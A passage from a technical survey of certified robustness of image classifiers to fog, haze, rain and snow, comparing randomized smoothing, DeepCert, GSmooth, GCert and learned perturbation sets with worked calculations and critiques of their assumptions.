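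| pA | pB | R (per metre) | Meteorological optical range at R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0022 | about 1,340 m |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0161 | 186 m |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0391 | 77 m |
| 0.99993 | 0.00007 | 0.0889 | 34 m |

The last row shows the best possible result from 100,000 samples at a 0.1% risk of error, reached only if the network is right on every sample. The 186 m certificate covers the Foggy Cityscapes levels 0.005 and 0.01, every value between them, and the untested value 0.015, but not the densest level, 0.02.

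The worst case that the bound allows for in fog is a quite ordinary network. Suppose a network recognises a car in all fog below 0.023 per metre (a visibility of 130 m) and always gives the same wrong answer in thicker fog. Random fog with a mean of 0.01 stays below 0.023 in 90% of draws, so pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1. As the fog already in the image thickens, more draws push the total past 0.023. Wrong answers outnumber right ones once the existing fog exceeds 0.0161, which is exactly the certified radius.

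In this example, the network alone was reliable down to 130 m and the smoothed classifier only down to 186 m. But random samples from the network alone could not have proved the 130 m limit.

The choice of mean matters a lot. In their blur experiments on ImageNet, Li and colleagues varied the mean while keeping the target squared radius at 36. The last column is calculated from the formula for R with pB = 1 − pA.

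| Mean of the random blur | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at 36 | pA needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.4% | 0.0% | 0.9996 |
| 10 | 59.2% | 51.6% | 0.986 |
| 20 | 53.2% | 48.4% | 0.917 |

With a mean of 5, the network has to be right almost every time, and no test image met that requirement. A mean of 20 lowers the requirement, but the heavier blur causes the network to make more errors. Random fog would involve the same tradeoff, because thin fog would make the requirement too strict and thick fog would cause too many errors.

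### Where real fog departs from the formula

The smoothed classifier has to add fog to each camera image, so it needs the distance to every object in view. A simulator has these distances, but on the road they would have to come from lidar or a second network that estimates depth, and fog degrades both. If the estimated distances change as the fog thickens, the fog densities no longer add and the proof doesn't apply.

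The airlight of the added fog also has to match that of the real fog. If the real fog is yellowish under street lamps and the classifier adds grey fog, the result is a mixture that no single fog of either colour would produce. At night, headlights and lamps also make the airlight vary across the image.

Real fog is often patchy. If the pattern of patches stayed fixed and only its overall strength varied, the densities would still add, because each pixel could have its own constant in place of d. But patches drift, and each new pattern defines a different transformation.

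The formula also omits light that droplets scatter more than once, which softens edges and puts halos around lamps. It fades the camera's noise along with the scene, although a real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog. An object 100 m away in fog at the certified limit keeps only a fifth of its contrast, so this noise could matter. The certificate still holds for the images the formula generates, but a photograph of real fog may not be among them. Measuring how much this matters for a trained network would require real foggy photographs.

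### Why snowfall resists the same proof

Li and colleagues require the parameters of any new transformation to completely determine the altered image. Fog meets this condition once the distances and the airlight are fixed. A snowfall strength of 0.5 is not enough to determine the image, because it does not specify where the flakes are.

The parameters could include the position and size of every flake. A thousand flakes would take 3,000 numbers, two for each position and one for each size. Adding a second snowfall of the same kind would then produce an image with 2,000 flakes, which 3,000 numbers cannot describe, so the transformation would no longer be resolvable.

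The proof still fails for snow if any number of flakes is allowed. It works for fog because random fog added to the clear image is often at least as dense as the fog in the foggy image, so the two distributions overlap. Random snow added to a clear image almost never puts flakes exactly where they are in a given snowy image, so the distributions hardly overlap and the certified radius falls to zero.

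Opaque flakes also destroy information, so nothing in the image can restore a brake light behind one. Fog weakens the contrast of a distant cyclist, but at least in the formula, this effect can be reversed exactly.

A much narrower proof would succeed if the pattern of flakes were fixed and only their opacity varied. If m is the thickness of the flake at each pixel, and zero where there is none, the fog formula applies with m in place of d and white in place of the airlight. The resulting certificate would hold for any opacity up to its limit, but only for that one pattern, and every flake moves by the next video frame. In GSmooth, Hao and colleagues avoided the need for a formula by training a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the weather transformation.

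### Exact verification of haze on traffic signs

With an explicit formula, it is also possible to certify an unsmoothed network with no risk of sampling error. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, did this for haze, using the simple formula

x' = (1 − ε)x + εC

where C is the haze colour and ε runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (a solid block of colour). The formula has no distances, so it treats everything in the image as equally far away. That would be a poor model of a street, but it is reasonable for a close crop of a traffic sign.

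In the fog formula, ε corresponds to 1 − exp(−βd) for a sign at distance d. An ε of 0.623 means a visibility of about three times the distance to the sign, or roughly 120 m for a sign 40 m away.

As ε grows, every pixel moves in a straight line from its clear value to the haze colour. The networks that Paterson and colleagues verified are built from units that pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, so they too consist of straight pieces. This makes the whole question a set of linear and piecewise linear constraints:

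- the image follows the haze formula;
- ε lies between 0 and a chosen limit p;
- the outputs are those the network computes for that image;
- some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one.

A verification program called Marabou searches for values that satisfy all four. If it proves that none exist, the network is correct for every haze level up to p. Otherwise it returns a haze level that causes an error. Marabou is complete, so with enough time it always reaches one answer or the other.

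The fog formula that includes distance would be harder for this kind of tool to handle, because pixels at different distances fade at different rates as the fog thickens, so the image follows a curve. A verifier could enclose the curve between straight lines, but the bound would be looser.

Paterson and colleagues verified two small networks on 30 pictures of one speed sign. They also searched for the limit on ε by testing, starting at ε = 0.5 and repeatedly halving the interval between a value that passed and one that failed. Testing and verification gave the same limit for all 30 pictures.

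The verified limits also confirm that robustness to pixel changes is a poor guide to robustness to weather. On one sign, the first network tolerated a change of only 0.002 in every pixel value and the second 0.006, so the second looked three times as robust. In haze the order reversed: the first network failed at 0.623 and the second at 0.525. On another sign, both networks had a pixel limit of 0.002, but the first withstood twice as much haze (0.451 against 0.225).

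A CIFAR-10 image of a truck shows why proofs are useful. In testing, the network first failed at ε = 0.365, where it classified the truck as a bird. Marabou found an earlier failure at 0.0723, where the network classified the truck as a car. The network made the same mistake at 0.15 but classified the image correctly at 0.18 and 0.2.

The halving search ended at 0.365, so it must have found an error at 0.5 and none at 0.25, and it then tested no haze lighter than 0.25. Testing at every tenth would have caught this error at 0.1, so the search was partly at fault. A complete verifier doesn't depend on the choice of test levels.

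A network can withstand haze for a bad reason. In tests of two larger networks, accuracy on one of the seven speed signs hardly fell even as the haze became total. Paterson and colleagues found that both networks assign a solid block of haze colour to that class, so they would report that speed limit when shown nothing but haze. For many pictures of this sign, a certificate up to ε = 1 might well be valid, even though haze completely hides the sign at that level.

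Testing also showed that the most accurate network in clear air may not be the most accurate in haze. One of the larger networks had the highest accuracy on clear images, at 98.8%, but as haze increased, the other, which scored 98.4% on clear images, became more accurate at about ε = 0.7. Paterson and colleagues suggest that a car with a haze sensor could switch between networks as conditions change.

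Exact verification for fog has so far worked only on a small scale. The two verified sign networks had accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7% on images 32 pixels wide, and the network that misread the truck classified only 49% of clear CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Paterson and colleagues did not report proofs for their larger and more accurate convolutional networks. Smoothing works at the scale of ImageNet, but its guarantee is probabilistic. Because a driving system needs a large, accurate network, smoothing is currently the more practical method, if someone can supply the distances that the fog formula requires.

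## GSmooth: a learned model of the weather effect, and safe regions for users

Unlike uniform fog, many image effects are not resolvable and exist only as computer programs, with no formula to analyse. Hao and colleagues designed GSmooth (generalized randomized smoothing) for these effects. They train a surrogate network to imitate the program, then certify a smoothed classifier against the surrogate.

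Hao and colleagues open their paper with an illustration of snow, from which they conclude that empirical robustness may not be enough for autonomous driving. They write that a car can meet image changes of any kind and strength, so an "ideal safe model should tell users its safe regions". The three severities in the illustration (0.3, 0.5 and 1.0) only convey the idea. The results tables don't include snow, fog or rain, and none of the test images comes from driving.

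### How the surrogate makes a proof possible

The work starts with an ordinary image-editing program that applies the effect, such as zoom blur, the streaking that appears when a camera zooms during an exposure. Hao and colleagues run the program on clear images at random severities and train the surrogate to reproduce the results. The surrogate has a particular form:

τ(θ, x) = H(F1(θ) + F2(x))

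The network F2 turns the image x into a list of numbers, and F1 turns the severity θ into a list of the same length. The surrogate adds the two lists, and the network H turns the sum back into an image. A linear F1, written A1θ + b1, proved accurate enough. Because F1 is linear, each extra unit of severity changes the sum by the same amount, A1.

The smoothed classifier applies the surrogate to whatever image it receives, each time with a new random severity θ. Suppose the image already carries the effect at severity ξ, and call it y(ξ). The inner list is then

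A1θ + b1 + F2(y(ξ))

If F2(y(ξ)) grew by exactly A1 for each unit of ξ, the effect would be additive, like uniform fog, and severity already in the image would be interchangeable with severity added by the classifier. In general, F2(y(ξ)) changes at a different rate. Hao and colleagues call the difference between that rate and A1 the residual, which is the part of the effect that no change in θ can reproduce.

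GSmooth covers the residual by adding random noise to every number in the inner list. A small increase in ξ then has the same effect on the list as small shifts in two random quantities, θ and the added noise. The shift in θ accounts for the resolvable part of the effect, and the shift in the noise accounts for the residual. The proof follows these shifts from the clear image up to severity ξ to bound how much the average output can change.

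The surrogate is therefore part of the classifier, and a car using GSmooth would have to run it many times on every camera frame. The underlying network must also handle the extra noise, so Hao and colleagues include that noise in the training images. In their sample pictures, noise in the inner list blurs an image about as severely as pixel noise but preserves shapes better.

### A worked radius

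With bell-curve noise in both places, the certified radius is

R = (Ψ(pA) − Ψ(pB)) / (2M*)

M* = max over ξ of √(1/σ1² + ‖∂F2(y(ξ))/∂ξ − A1‖²/σ2²)

Here σ1 is the standard deviation of the random severities and σ2 is that of the extra noise. The expression between the double bars is the residual, and the bars denote its size. The symbols pA, pB and Ψ mean the same as in ordinary smoothing.

M* is the maximum rate at which the noise shifts, in standard deviations per unit of severity. For an invented example, let σ1 = 0.5, σ2 = 0.1, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. With these probabilities, the noise can shift by a total of 1.28 standard deviations before the leading class can lose. Without a residual, one unit of severity shifts the noise by 1/0.5 = 2 standard deviations, so R is 1.28/2, or about 0.64, the same as for an additive effect.

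Now let the residual have size 0.2. One unit of severity still shifts the random severities by 2 standard deviations, but it also shifts the extra noise by 0.2/0.1 = 2 standard deviations. The two shifts are at right angles, so they combine by Pythagoras to √8 ≈ 2.83. R therefore falls to about 0.45.

| Size of residual | σ2 | M* | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 2.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.83 | 0.45 |
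| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 0.13 |

Doubling the extra noise gives a larger radius in the third row only because the example keeps pA at 0.9. Stronger noise makes the network err more often. If pA fell below about 0.84 and pB rose to match, the radius would be smaller than with the weaker noise.

Hao and colleagues measured this tradeoff for rotational blur on CIFAR-10. With σ1 at 0.5, certified accuracy was 46.5% for σ2 = 0.05 and 48.4% for σ2 = 0.1, but dropped to 18.3% for σ2 = 0.25. They do not explain why their main results give only 39.7% for the same blur and dataset.

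So far the radius applies to the surrogate's images. To extend it to the real program, Hao and colleagues assume that the two never differ by more than ε in pixel distance. Their Theorem 3 then gives a radius for the real effect of at least

R(1 − Aε)

where A is a constant that depends on how steeply the surrogate's parts respond to their inputs. If Aε is 0.1, the radius in the example drops from 0.45 to about 0.41.

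### Certified accuracy on small images

GSmooth computes a radius for each image, which a safe region would need, but the main results report certified accuracy at one preset radius per effect. Hao and colleagues used three datasets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The table shows the CIFAR-10 results. A dash means they give no figure, and the severity units differ between rows.

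| Effect, with Hao and colleagues' preset radius | GSmooth, certified | *TSS*, certified | GSmooth under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur (4) | 67.4% | 63.6% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| Shift (20) | 82.2% | 80.8% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
| Rotation (10°) | 65.6% | 70.6% | 68.4% | 65.4% |
| Rotational blur (10) | 39.7% | – | 45.0% | 33.1% |
| Defocus blur (5) | 25.0% | – | 25.5% | 16.6% |
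| Zoom blur (0.5) | 44.6% | – | – | – |
| Pixelation (0.5) | 45.3% | – | 49.2% | 38.2% |

The results in the last four rows are the paper's main achievement, because none of the other methods tested could certify these effects. *TSS* did better on rotation, probably because Li and colleagues worked out a more precise bound for that transformation.

Certified accuracy fell quickly as the classification task became harder. For zoom blur, it was 93.9% on handwritten digits, 44.6% on CIFAR-10 and 14.2% on CIFAR-100. For defocus blur, the effect in the table that most resembles a wet lens, it was 89.2%, 25.0% and 13.1% on the same three datasets. Street scenes are larger and more cluttered than these images, so there is little reason to expect better figures for them.

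### Accuracy under attack

Hao and colleagues checked the certificates by attacking the classifiers with a step-by-step search for harmful parameters that accounted for the smoothing noise. Under Gaussian blur, GSmooth kept 68.1% accuracy, compared with 3.4% for an ordinary network. But Gaussian blur is additive and needs no surrogate, so this result is weak evidence of how well GSmooth handles learned effects. For rotational blur, defocus blur and pixelation, which do need a surrogate, GSmooth's advantage was 9 to 12 percentage points.

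Hao and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was above certified accuracy for every effect they attacked. They take this as a sign that the certified bounds are tight, and for defocus blur the two figures are only half a percentage point apart. Accuracy under attack cannot fall below certified accuracy if the certificate is valid, but an invalid certificate can produce the same result if the attack misses the worst case. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) makes the same comparison for network intrusion detection and calls it a consistency check, not a replacement for the formal guarantee.

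GSmooth was also tested on ready-made corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C, without a search for the worst parameter. It was more accurate than AugMix on five of the six effects, by between 1.9 points for motion blur and 25.8 for pixelation (76.7% against 50.9%). AugMix was more accurate on brightness, with 82.4% against 72.1%. *TSS* came within two points of GSmooth on every effect, so the surrogate can't explain most of GSmooth's advantage over AugMix.

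CIFAR-10-C also contains snow, frost and fog. For the comparison, Hao and colleagues chose only deterministic corruptions, which always alter a given clear image in the same way. This excludes randomly placed snowflakes.

### Where estimates enter the proof

The small, chosen error probability covers sampling errors in pA and pB, a familiar risk of smoothing, but M*, A and ε need separate treatment. M* usually has an exact formula for resolvable effects such as brightness and contrast, while the appendix describes a numerical search for learned effects.

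The search has two parts. The first goes through the range of severities to find where M* is largest. Hao and colleagues consider this practical when the effect has few parameters but challenging when it has many. The second computes the size of the residual at a given severity. Doing this directly would take one backward pass through the network for every number in the image, or 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 picture. They instead look for the direction in which the residual is largest, which needs only one pass per step.

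Both parts can miss the true maximum, and an M* that is too small gives a radius that is too large. Suppose the search finds 2.83 in the worked example, but the true maximum is 3.2, at a severity between two tested values. The correct radius is then 0.40 instead of 0.45. A grid of weather tests has the same weakness. *TSS* closes the gap for rotation with a proven bound, but Hao and colleagues give no comparable bound for M*.

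M* also depends on the image, because the residual involves F2(y(ξ)) and y(ξ) comes from the image. The GSmooth paper does not state whether the search was repeated for each test image. If a value from sample images was reused, a new image with a larger residual could receive an invalid certificate.

The surrogate error is harder to judge. Hao and colleagues report that their certified accuracies include the correction from Theorem 3, and claim that the error has a negligible effect in practice. But they give no value for ε or A and no procedure for measuring either. They also don't prove a bound on ε that holds for all images; the theorem assumes that the error is small enough. The certificates for defocus blur and pixelation therefore rest on unverified assumptions that the certificate for Gaussian blur doesn't need.

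A developer could fill part of this gap for recorded images by running both the real program and the surrogate at many severities and measuring the difference. But a small ε would be harder to achieve for larger images. If the surrogate is wrong by one brightness step out of 256 in every colour value, the pixel distance is about 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 9.8, or 45 times as much, for a 1920 by 1080 camera frame. If Aε were 0.1 for the small picture and A stayed the same, Aε would be 4.5 for the camera frame, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. A would probably change with a different surrogate, but nobody can tell whether it would rise or fall without measuring it.

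The percentage correction also seems too lenient for borderline images. A pixelation program draws a whole number of blocks, so its output changes in small jumps as severity rises. An image that the smoothed classifier only just labels "car" instead of "truck" might have a radius of 0.01, which a 10% correction reduces to 0.009. If the program's output jumps at 0.005, that jump alone could change the label. Limiting ε limits the size of the jump but not the severity at which it occurs. A safer correction would subtract a fixed amount from every radius, so a borderline image would lose its certificate.

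### What happens if the effect is snow

The surrogate's formula allows for snow, but the training procedure is poorly suited to randomly placed flakes. Hao and colleagues train the surrogate to minimise the average absolute difference between its images and the program's. When the program places flakes at random and the surrogate receives only a severity, the surrogate minimises this difference by predicting the median value of each pixel. If flakes cover a given pixel in 10% of the training images, its median is the value without a flake. The trained surrogate would therefore omit the flakes and reproduce only the brightening or dimming that the program applies consistently.

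The error would then be far too large for Theorem 3. If flakes cover a tenth of a CIFAR-10 picture and change each colour value they cover by half the full range, the distance between the snowy picture and the surrogate's version is 8.8. That is about 40 times the distance that would result if every colour value in the picture were off by one brightness step.

The surrogate could also receive the position and size of every flake, but this would require finding the maximum M* over thousands of parameters, which Hao and colleagues describe as a challenge. The radius would also be hard to interpret. For example, a radius of 0.5 in straight-line distance would allow one flake of size 0.5, or a thousand equal flakes of size 0.016 each.

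Ordinary smoothing fails on snow because random snowfalls lack overlap. The extra noise in every inner number solves this problem by guaranteeing some overlap, but it comes with a large residual. If a unit of severity moved the inner list by 8.8 and A1 accounted for none of it, M* in the worked example would be about 88 and the certified radius about 0.015.

Generators can learn to reproduce the texture of snow and the streaks of rain, and *From Snow to Rain* (2026) uses such generators to train classifiers for the traffic signs of CURE-TSR. It measures the classifiers' accuracy and calibration (how well their confidence matches their success rate) at several severities. Robey similarly used generators for training. But a generator that is good enough for training may be too inaccurate for a certificate, since training only needs useful examples.

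For real weather, ε may be impossible to measure. A program can produce clear and snowy versions of the same picture, but a camera can't photograph a street with and without snow at the same moment. Machiraju and Balasubramanian's fog generator, for example, was trained without correct foggy versions of its scenes. A surrogate trained this way could produce convincing snow, but we wouldn't know how far its images were from the true snowy ones.

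### Later work on smoothing

*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) instead certifies combinations of resolvable effects, such as a change in contrast together with a shift. The method calculates how fast the smoothed classifier's output can change as the parameters change, then adds up this rate along a path from the clear image to the altered one. If the total is smaller than the classifier's margin, the label stays the same everywhere on the path. The certified region can therefore be irregular. It might extend far in brightness but only a little in contrast, which would suit weather better than a single radius.

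They need to compute the rates only once for each network and transformation. After that, certifying a new image takes no more computation than one smoothed prediction, for which they used 1,000 samples. On 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy for shifts of up to 56 pixels was 49%, compared with 28% for *TSS*.

Certified accuracy was 69% when only brightness changed, by up to 40%, but 6% when brightness and contrast each varied by 20% and the image shifted by up to 15 pixels. Korzh and colleagues explain that averaging over combined changes often gives the correct class a probability below one half, the minimum their method requires. They tested no weather effects, but the result matters for weather because snow and fog alter brightness, contrast and sharpness together.

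In their comparison, Korzh and colleagues list GSmooth's certified accuracy for Gaussian blur as 0.0% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while Hao and colleagues report 67.4% on CIFAR-10. Both groups went up to a blur of 4 and used 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10, so neither the severity range nor the type of network explains the gap. For additive effects, GSmooth's formula is essentially that of *TSS*, which scored 75.4% in the same comparison. A different choice of noise may be the cause, but Korzh and colleagues do not explain the zero.

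Korzh and colleagues consider GSmooth unsuited to large image collections because it needs a surrogate. Their *General Lipschitz* avoids surrogates by leaving out non-resolvable effects, an omission they call its major limitation. It also relies on numerical estimates. By one standard inequality, estimating a probability distribution to within 0.01, with a 0.1% risk of error, takes about 38,000 samples, and estimating it to within 0.001 takes about 3.8 million. Even then, the inequality doesn't cover every quantity in their proof.

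*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) uses a learned image generator for smoothing, but doesn't model weather. It averages a classifier's output over generated views of a radar image, as if taken from other angles. This made the classifier more accurate both under attack and on unaltered images. With the same number of classifier runs, it was substantially more robust than smoothing with pixel noise, although generating the views took extra computation. The reported gains are in empirical robustness, so they don't provide the missing bound on the generator's error.

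## GCert: rain and fog certificates for a steering network

GCert, a 2023 certification framework by Yuan and colleagues, certifies a steering network on driving images against learned rain and fog. The images have 32 times as many pixels as the hazy traffic signs of Paterson and colleagues. The certificates are deterministic and apply to the network itself, not to a smoothed version of it. Hao and colleagues also learned image effects that have no formula, but they did not certify against weather or on driving images.

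### Weather as a line

GCert's generator G turns a list of numbers, which is a point in the model's latent space, into an image. In an ordinary generator, moving the point may change several things together, such as the light, the road and the car ahead. Yuan and colleagues train theirs so that one direction in latent space corresponds to one effect, such as fog.

Let z be the point that produces the clear image and z' the point that produces the strongest fog under study. All the fog in between then has the form

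G(z + t(z' − z)) for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1

As t goes from 0 to 1, the point moves along a straight line segment. A verification program joins the generator to the steering network f and treats the two as one network, with the segment as the only input. If the program proves that the output stays the same along the whole segment, the certificate covers every severity from clear air to the limit.

This works only if the segment contains the right images. Yuan and colleagues require independence, meaning that moving along the fog direction changes only the fog, and continuity, meaning that the image changes gradually.

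For effects such as the pose of a face, GCert keeps changes independent by calculating how each pixel responds to small moves in latent space, then extracting perpendicular directions. For weather, it trains a separate generator for each effect using cycle consistency, which means that adding fog to an image and then removing it should return the original image. This makes the generator less likely to move a lane line when it adds fog.

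For continuity, they add a penalty to the generator's training. The program draws two random latent points, z₁ and z₂, and a random fraction γ. It then compares the image at the point in between with a blend of the two end images. The penalty that would reward an exact blend is

‖(1 − γ)G(z₁) + γG(z₂) − G((1 − γ)z₁ + γz₂)‖²

The example on GCert's code page, *Research Artifact of USENIX Security 2023 Paper*, has a minus sign in front of (1 − γ)G(z₁). With that sign, swapping z₁ and z₂ and replacing γ by 1 − γ leaves the middle point unchanged but reverses the sign of its target image. Both orders are equally likely, so on average the penalty favors small pixel values instead of the intended smooth transition.

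The sign may be an error in the write-up, or the generators may be smooth enough without the penalty. In 10,000 checks on rotated, shifted, scaled and sheared images, every intermediate image passed, but the checks did not include rain or fog. A faulty penalty wouldn't invalidate a proof, because the verifier analyses the trained generator, but it could make the images on the segment resemble thickening fog less closely.

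Even the correct penalty favours a particular kind of weather. If medium fog is a blend of the clear and foggy images, each pixel moves in a straight line towards its foggy value as the fog thickens, as in the simple haze formula. For rain, the same blend gives all the streaks of a heavy shower at half opacity, whereas a real light shower has fewer or smaller drops.

### Why a line is cheaper to check

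Like the sign networks in the haze proofs, many networks are piecewise linear, and on a line each piece is easy to find. Take an invented network with two units, where the margin of the correct answer over its rival is

0.2 − max(0, t − 0.3) + 3·max(0, t − 0.6)

The units switch on at t = 0.3 and t = 0.6. Between the switching points the margin is a straight line, so its lowest value must lie at the end of a piece. Four calculations are enough:

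| t | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The network fails at 0.6. Solving for a margin of zero shows that it fails everywhere between 0.5 and 0.65, and nowhere else.

If the input is a region with many dimensions, the pieces are regions too, and n units can be on or off in up to 2ⁿ combinations. If the input is a segment, a layer of N units cuts each existing piece into at most N + 1 new ones, so L layers produce at most (N + 1)ᴸ pieces. For a fixed number of layers, this bound is polynomial in N. Yuan and colleagues describe the saving as a reduction in computation from exponential to polynomial.

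The exact proofs on handwritten digits took less than four seconds per image for the largest networks. They covered rotation, shifts and scaling, chosen because degrees and pixels are easy to interpret. The proofs also required the generator to be piecewise linear.

The same calculation can show how much of the segment is safe. The invented network gives the correct answer on 85% of its line. For pairs of face photographs, Yuan and colleagues proved that a recognition network kept its answer for between 60.3% and 69.7% of the changes to the eyes, such as closing them or adding glasses. A similar figure for rain would be a share of the generator's line and would not measure how often each strength of rain occurs on the road.

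### Five hundred driving images

The driving experiment uses 500 randomly chosen images, each 256 by 128 pixels. Its verifier is AI2, which is incomplete rather than exact but can handle larger images. Severity is a weight between 0 and 1, and the table shows the share of images for which AI2 proved that the steering decision stays the same.

| Severity limit | Weight | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
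| Small | 0.2 | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| Heavy | 0.8 | 70.9% | 61.7% |

A proof up to 0.8 also covers 0.5, so the fog column gives a rough distribution of certified radii. The radius is at least 0.8 for 61.7% of images, between 0.5 and 0.8 for 13.5%, and between 0.2 and 0.5 for 21.0%. For the remaining 3.8%, AI2 could not prove even light fog harmless. Four of the six percentages don't equal a whole number of images out of 500 (70.9% would be 354.5), so they may be averages over more than one run.

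Yuan and colleagues suggest that fog is harder than rain because it hides details such as the yellow road markings. They left out rotations and similar changes because these alter the road's geometry and therefore the correct steering angle.

"Heavy" means only a weight of 0.8. The training images were made with the built-in weather filters of imgaug, an image-editing library, and the example code for fog uses the library's default settings. The filter receives an ordinary image without distance data, so the 0.8 doesn't correspond to any visibility in metres.

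### When two steering angles count as the same

The certified property requires the network's output to stay the same. This is clear for a label such as "pedestrian", but a steering angle is a number, and strict equality would fail if it moved from 4.00 to 4.01 degrees in light fog. A success rate of 97.5% therefore suggests that Yuan and colleagues either allowed a tolerance or sorted the angles into classes. They mention neither in their description of the experiment.

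The choice could change the results considerably. With classes five degrees wide, a change from 0.1 to 4.9 degrees would count as retained, while a change from 4.9 to 5.1 would count as a failure. A tolerance of one degree would reverse both verdicts. The published material doesn't show which rule applied. *USENIX’23 Artifact Appendix* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) gives one basic test in its instructions for reusing the code, and that test trains a generator on geometric changes.

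Zhong and colleagues accepted an angle if it was close enough to the recorded one. *Verification of Steering Angle Safety for Self-Driving Cars Using Convex Optimization* uses a better-defined test, which judges the predicted angle with a technique from fail-safe trajectory planning, a way of calculating routes that keep a car safe in an emergency. Wu, Zhang and colleagues built this test into an existing verifier for image classifiers and tried it on NVIDIA's steering design. Such a rule would allow a large change in angle on an empty, wide road and forbid a small one next to a lorry.

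Under any of these rules except the last two, a retained angle may, like a retained label, have been wrong from the start.

### Unproved images

For heavy fog, AI2 failed to certify 38.3% of the images. Because AI2 is incomplete, this figure may mix real failures with false alarms.

AI2 doesn't follow every image along the segment. At each layer it computes a simple shape that encloses all possible values, and the shape usually also includes values that no image produces. A toy calculation with plain intervals shows how this leads to a false alarm. Let one score be 0.5 + t and its rival's score be t. The margin is always 0.5, so the network never fails. A verifier that forgets that both scores depend on the same t calculates as follows:

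| Limit on t | First score | Rival score | Computed margin | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.7 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.3 | 0 to 0.8 | −0.3 to 1.3 | no |

AI2 can use shapes that represent such links, but it still loses precision at the units that switch on and off, and the loss tends to grow with the length of the segment. So part of the decline from 96.2% in small fog to 61.7% in heavy fog may come from the verifier's imprecision rather than from the network.

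For the unproved images, a search along the segment could find fog strengths that actually change the steering, which would settle those cases. An exact verifier could in principle settle the rest if the generator is piecewise linear and the number of pieces stays manageable, since the input is only a line.

### Fog outside the generator's range

A GCert certificate covers one line of images per scene. As with the fog formula, a photograph of the same street in real fog will almost never lie exactly within the modelled set, even if the generated fog looks convincing, so the proof doesn't cover it.

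Yuan and colleagues answer that GCert is data-driven, so a developer can cover a new effect by adding examples of it to the generator's training images. In their experience, a few dozen examples are enough. Because of continuity, the examples don't have to include every strength of the effect. In their conference slides, they give the example of rotation, where training on images turned by 30 degrees also makes the smaller angles available.

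This answers the complaint that GCert covers too few effects well, but it is less convincing on the gap between generated and real fog. Even if a developer adds more foggy photographs, a certificate still needs some measure of how far the generator's images lie from real ones, and the driving experiment doesn't provide one. The generator also produces the intermediate strengths by interpolation. One can measure whether an image has been rotated by the right angle, but there is no comparable measurement for fog at half strength.

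A wider set of images would be more likely to include the real one. But a set with two free parameters, such as density and patchiness, is a surface instead of a line, so the fast method of checking the ends of each piece no longer works in the same form.

### Does a small sampling error matter?

Yuan and colleagues left smoothing out of their comparison of how precisely different methods describe the altered images because they had reservations about probabilistic certificates. A camera that records 20 frames per second produces 72,000 frames an hour. If the car certified each frame at a 0.1% risk of error, up to 72 certificates an hour could be invalid on average.

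Defenders of smoothing can reply that the 0.1% is a setting, and that lowering it weakens the certificate only slightly. The calculation below shows how small the effect is for the earlier uniform-fog certificate, which used a mean random density of 0.01 per metre and 100,000 samples. It assumes that every answer other than the top one is the runner-up.

| Share of samples the network gets right | Visibility limit at a risk of 1 in 1,000 | Visibility limit at a risk of 1 in a billion |
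|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 190 m | about 193 m |
| 100% | about 34 m | about 38 m |

Making the risk a million times smaller shrinks the certified range of visibility by three or four metres. Invalid certificates would drop from 72 an hour to about one in 14,000 hours of driving.

Sampling error is thus a weak reason to reject smoothing for cars, because other errors are much larger. Nobody knows the probability that real fog falls outside GCert's line, but it is surely higher than one in a billion. GCert's guarantee is deterministic only for the step from the generator's images to the steering angle, which is not the most doubtful step.

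A stronger argument for GCert is that it certifies the network that would run in the car, which needs one pass per frame instead of the many that smoothing takes. Yuan and colleagues measured five to six seconds just to draw 100,000 altered images, and 0.05 seconds to draw a thousand. However, smoothing loses no precision as the network gets deeper.

### Weather learned from pairs of images

GCert had two predecessors that also defined an effect through a generator. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, start from pairs of images, one clear and one altered. Their generator g receives the clear image x and a latent list z, and the learned set is

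S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}

So the set is the image of a ball rather than of a line. The generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, learns from the pairs which latent values are typical for a given clear image.

Wong and Kolter define and measure how well the set matches the data, which is missing from the accounts of GSmooth and GCert. For each altered test image, they look for the closest image in the set. The average error on CIFAR-10 was 0.005. If this is the mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the typical error per colour value is the square root, 0.07, or about 18 of 256 brightness steps. They also prove that a well-trained generator of this kind keeps the error small. But both results concern averages, so an individual snowy image may lie much further from the set, and a certificate for that image would need its own bound.

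The CIFAR-10 set combines 12 effects from the blur, weather and digital groups of the standard corruption collection, all at the highest severity. The weather group includes snow, so snow is very probably one of the 12. Moving through the latent space can change one effect into another. In one illustration, an image goes from fog to defocus blur to pixelation. The radii 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 are the distances within which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the altered images lie, and none of them measures an amount of snow.

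Training against the worst images in the set greatly improved empirical robustness. In a search for harmful latent values within radius 10.2, an ordinary classifier kept 10.1% accuracy, while one trained this way kept 55.6%. Their accuracy on clear images was almost equal, at 95.2% and 94.6%.

To produce certificates, Wong and Kolter apply randomized smoothing to the latent list. Because latent values add, the usual proof works without the complications that arise in GSmooth. However, the calculation starts from the clear image x and adds the effect to it, so a car in a snowstorm can't repeat the calculation because it has only the snowy image.

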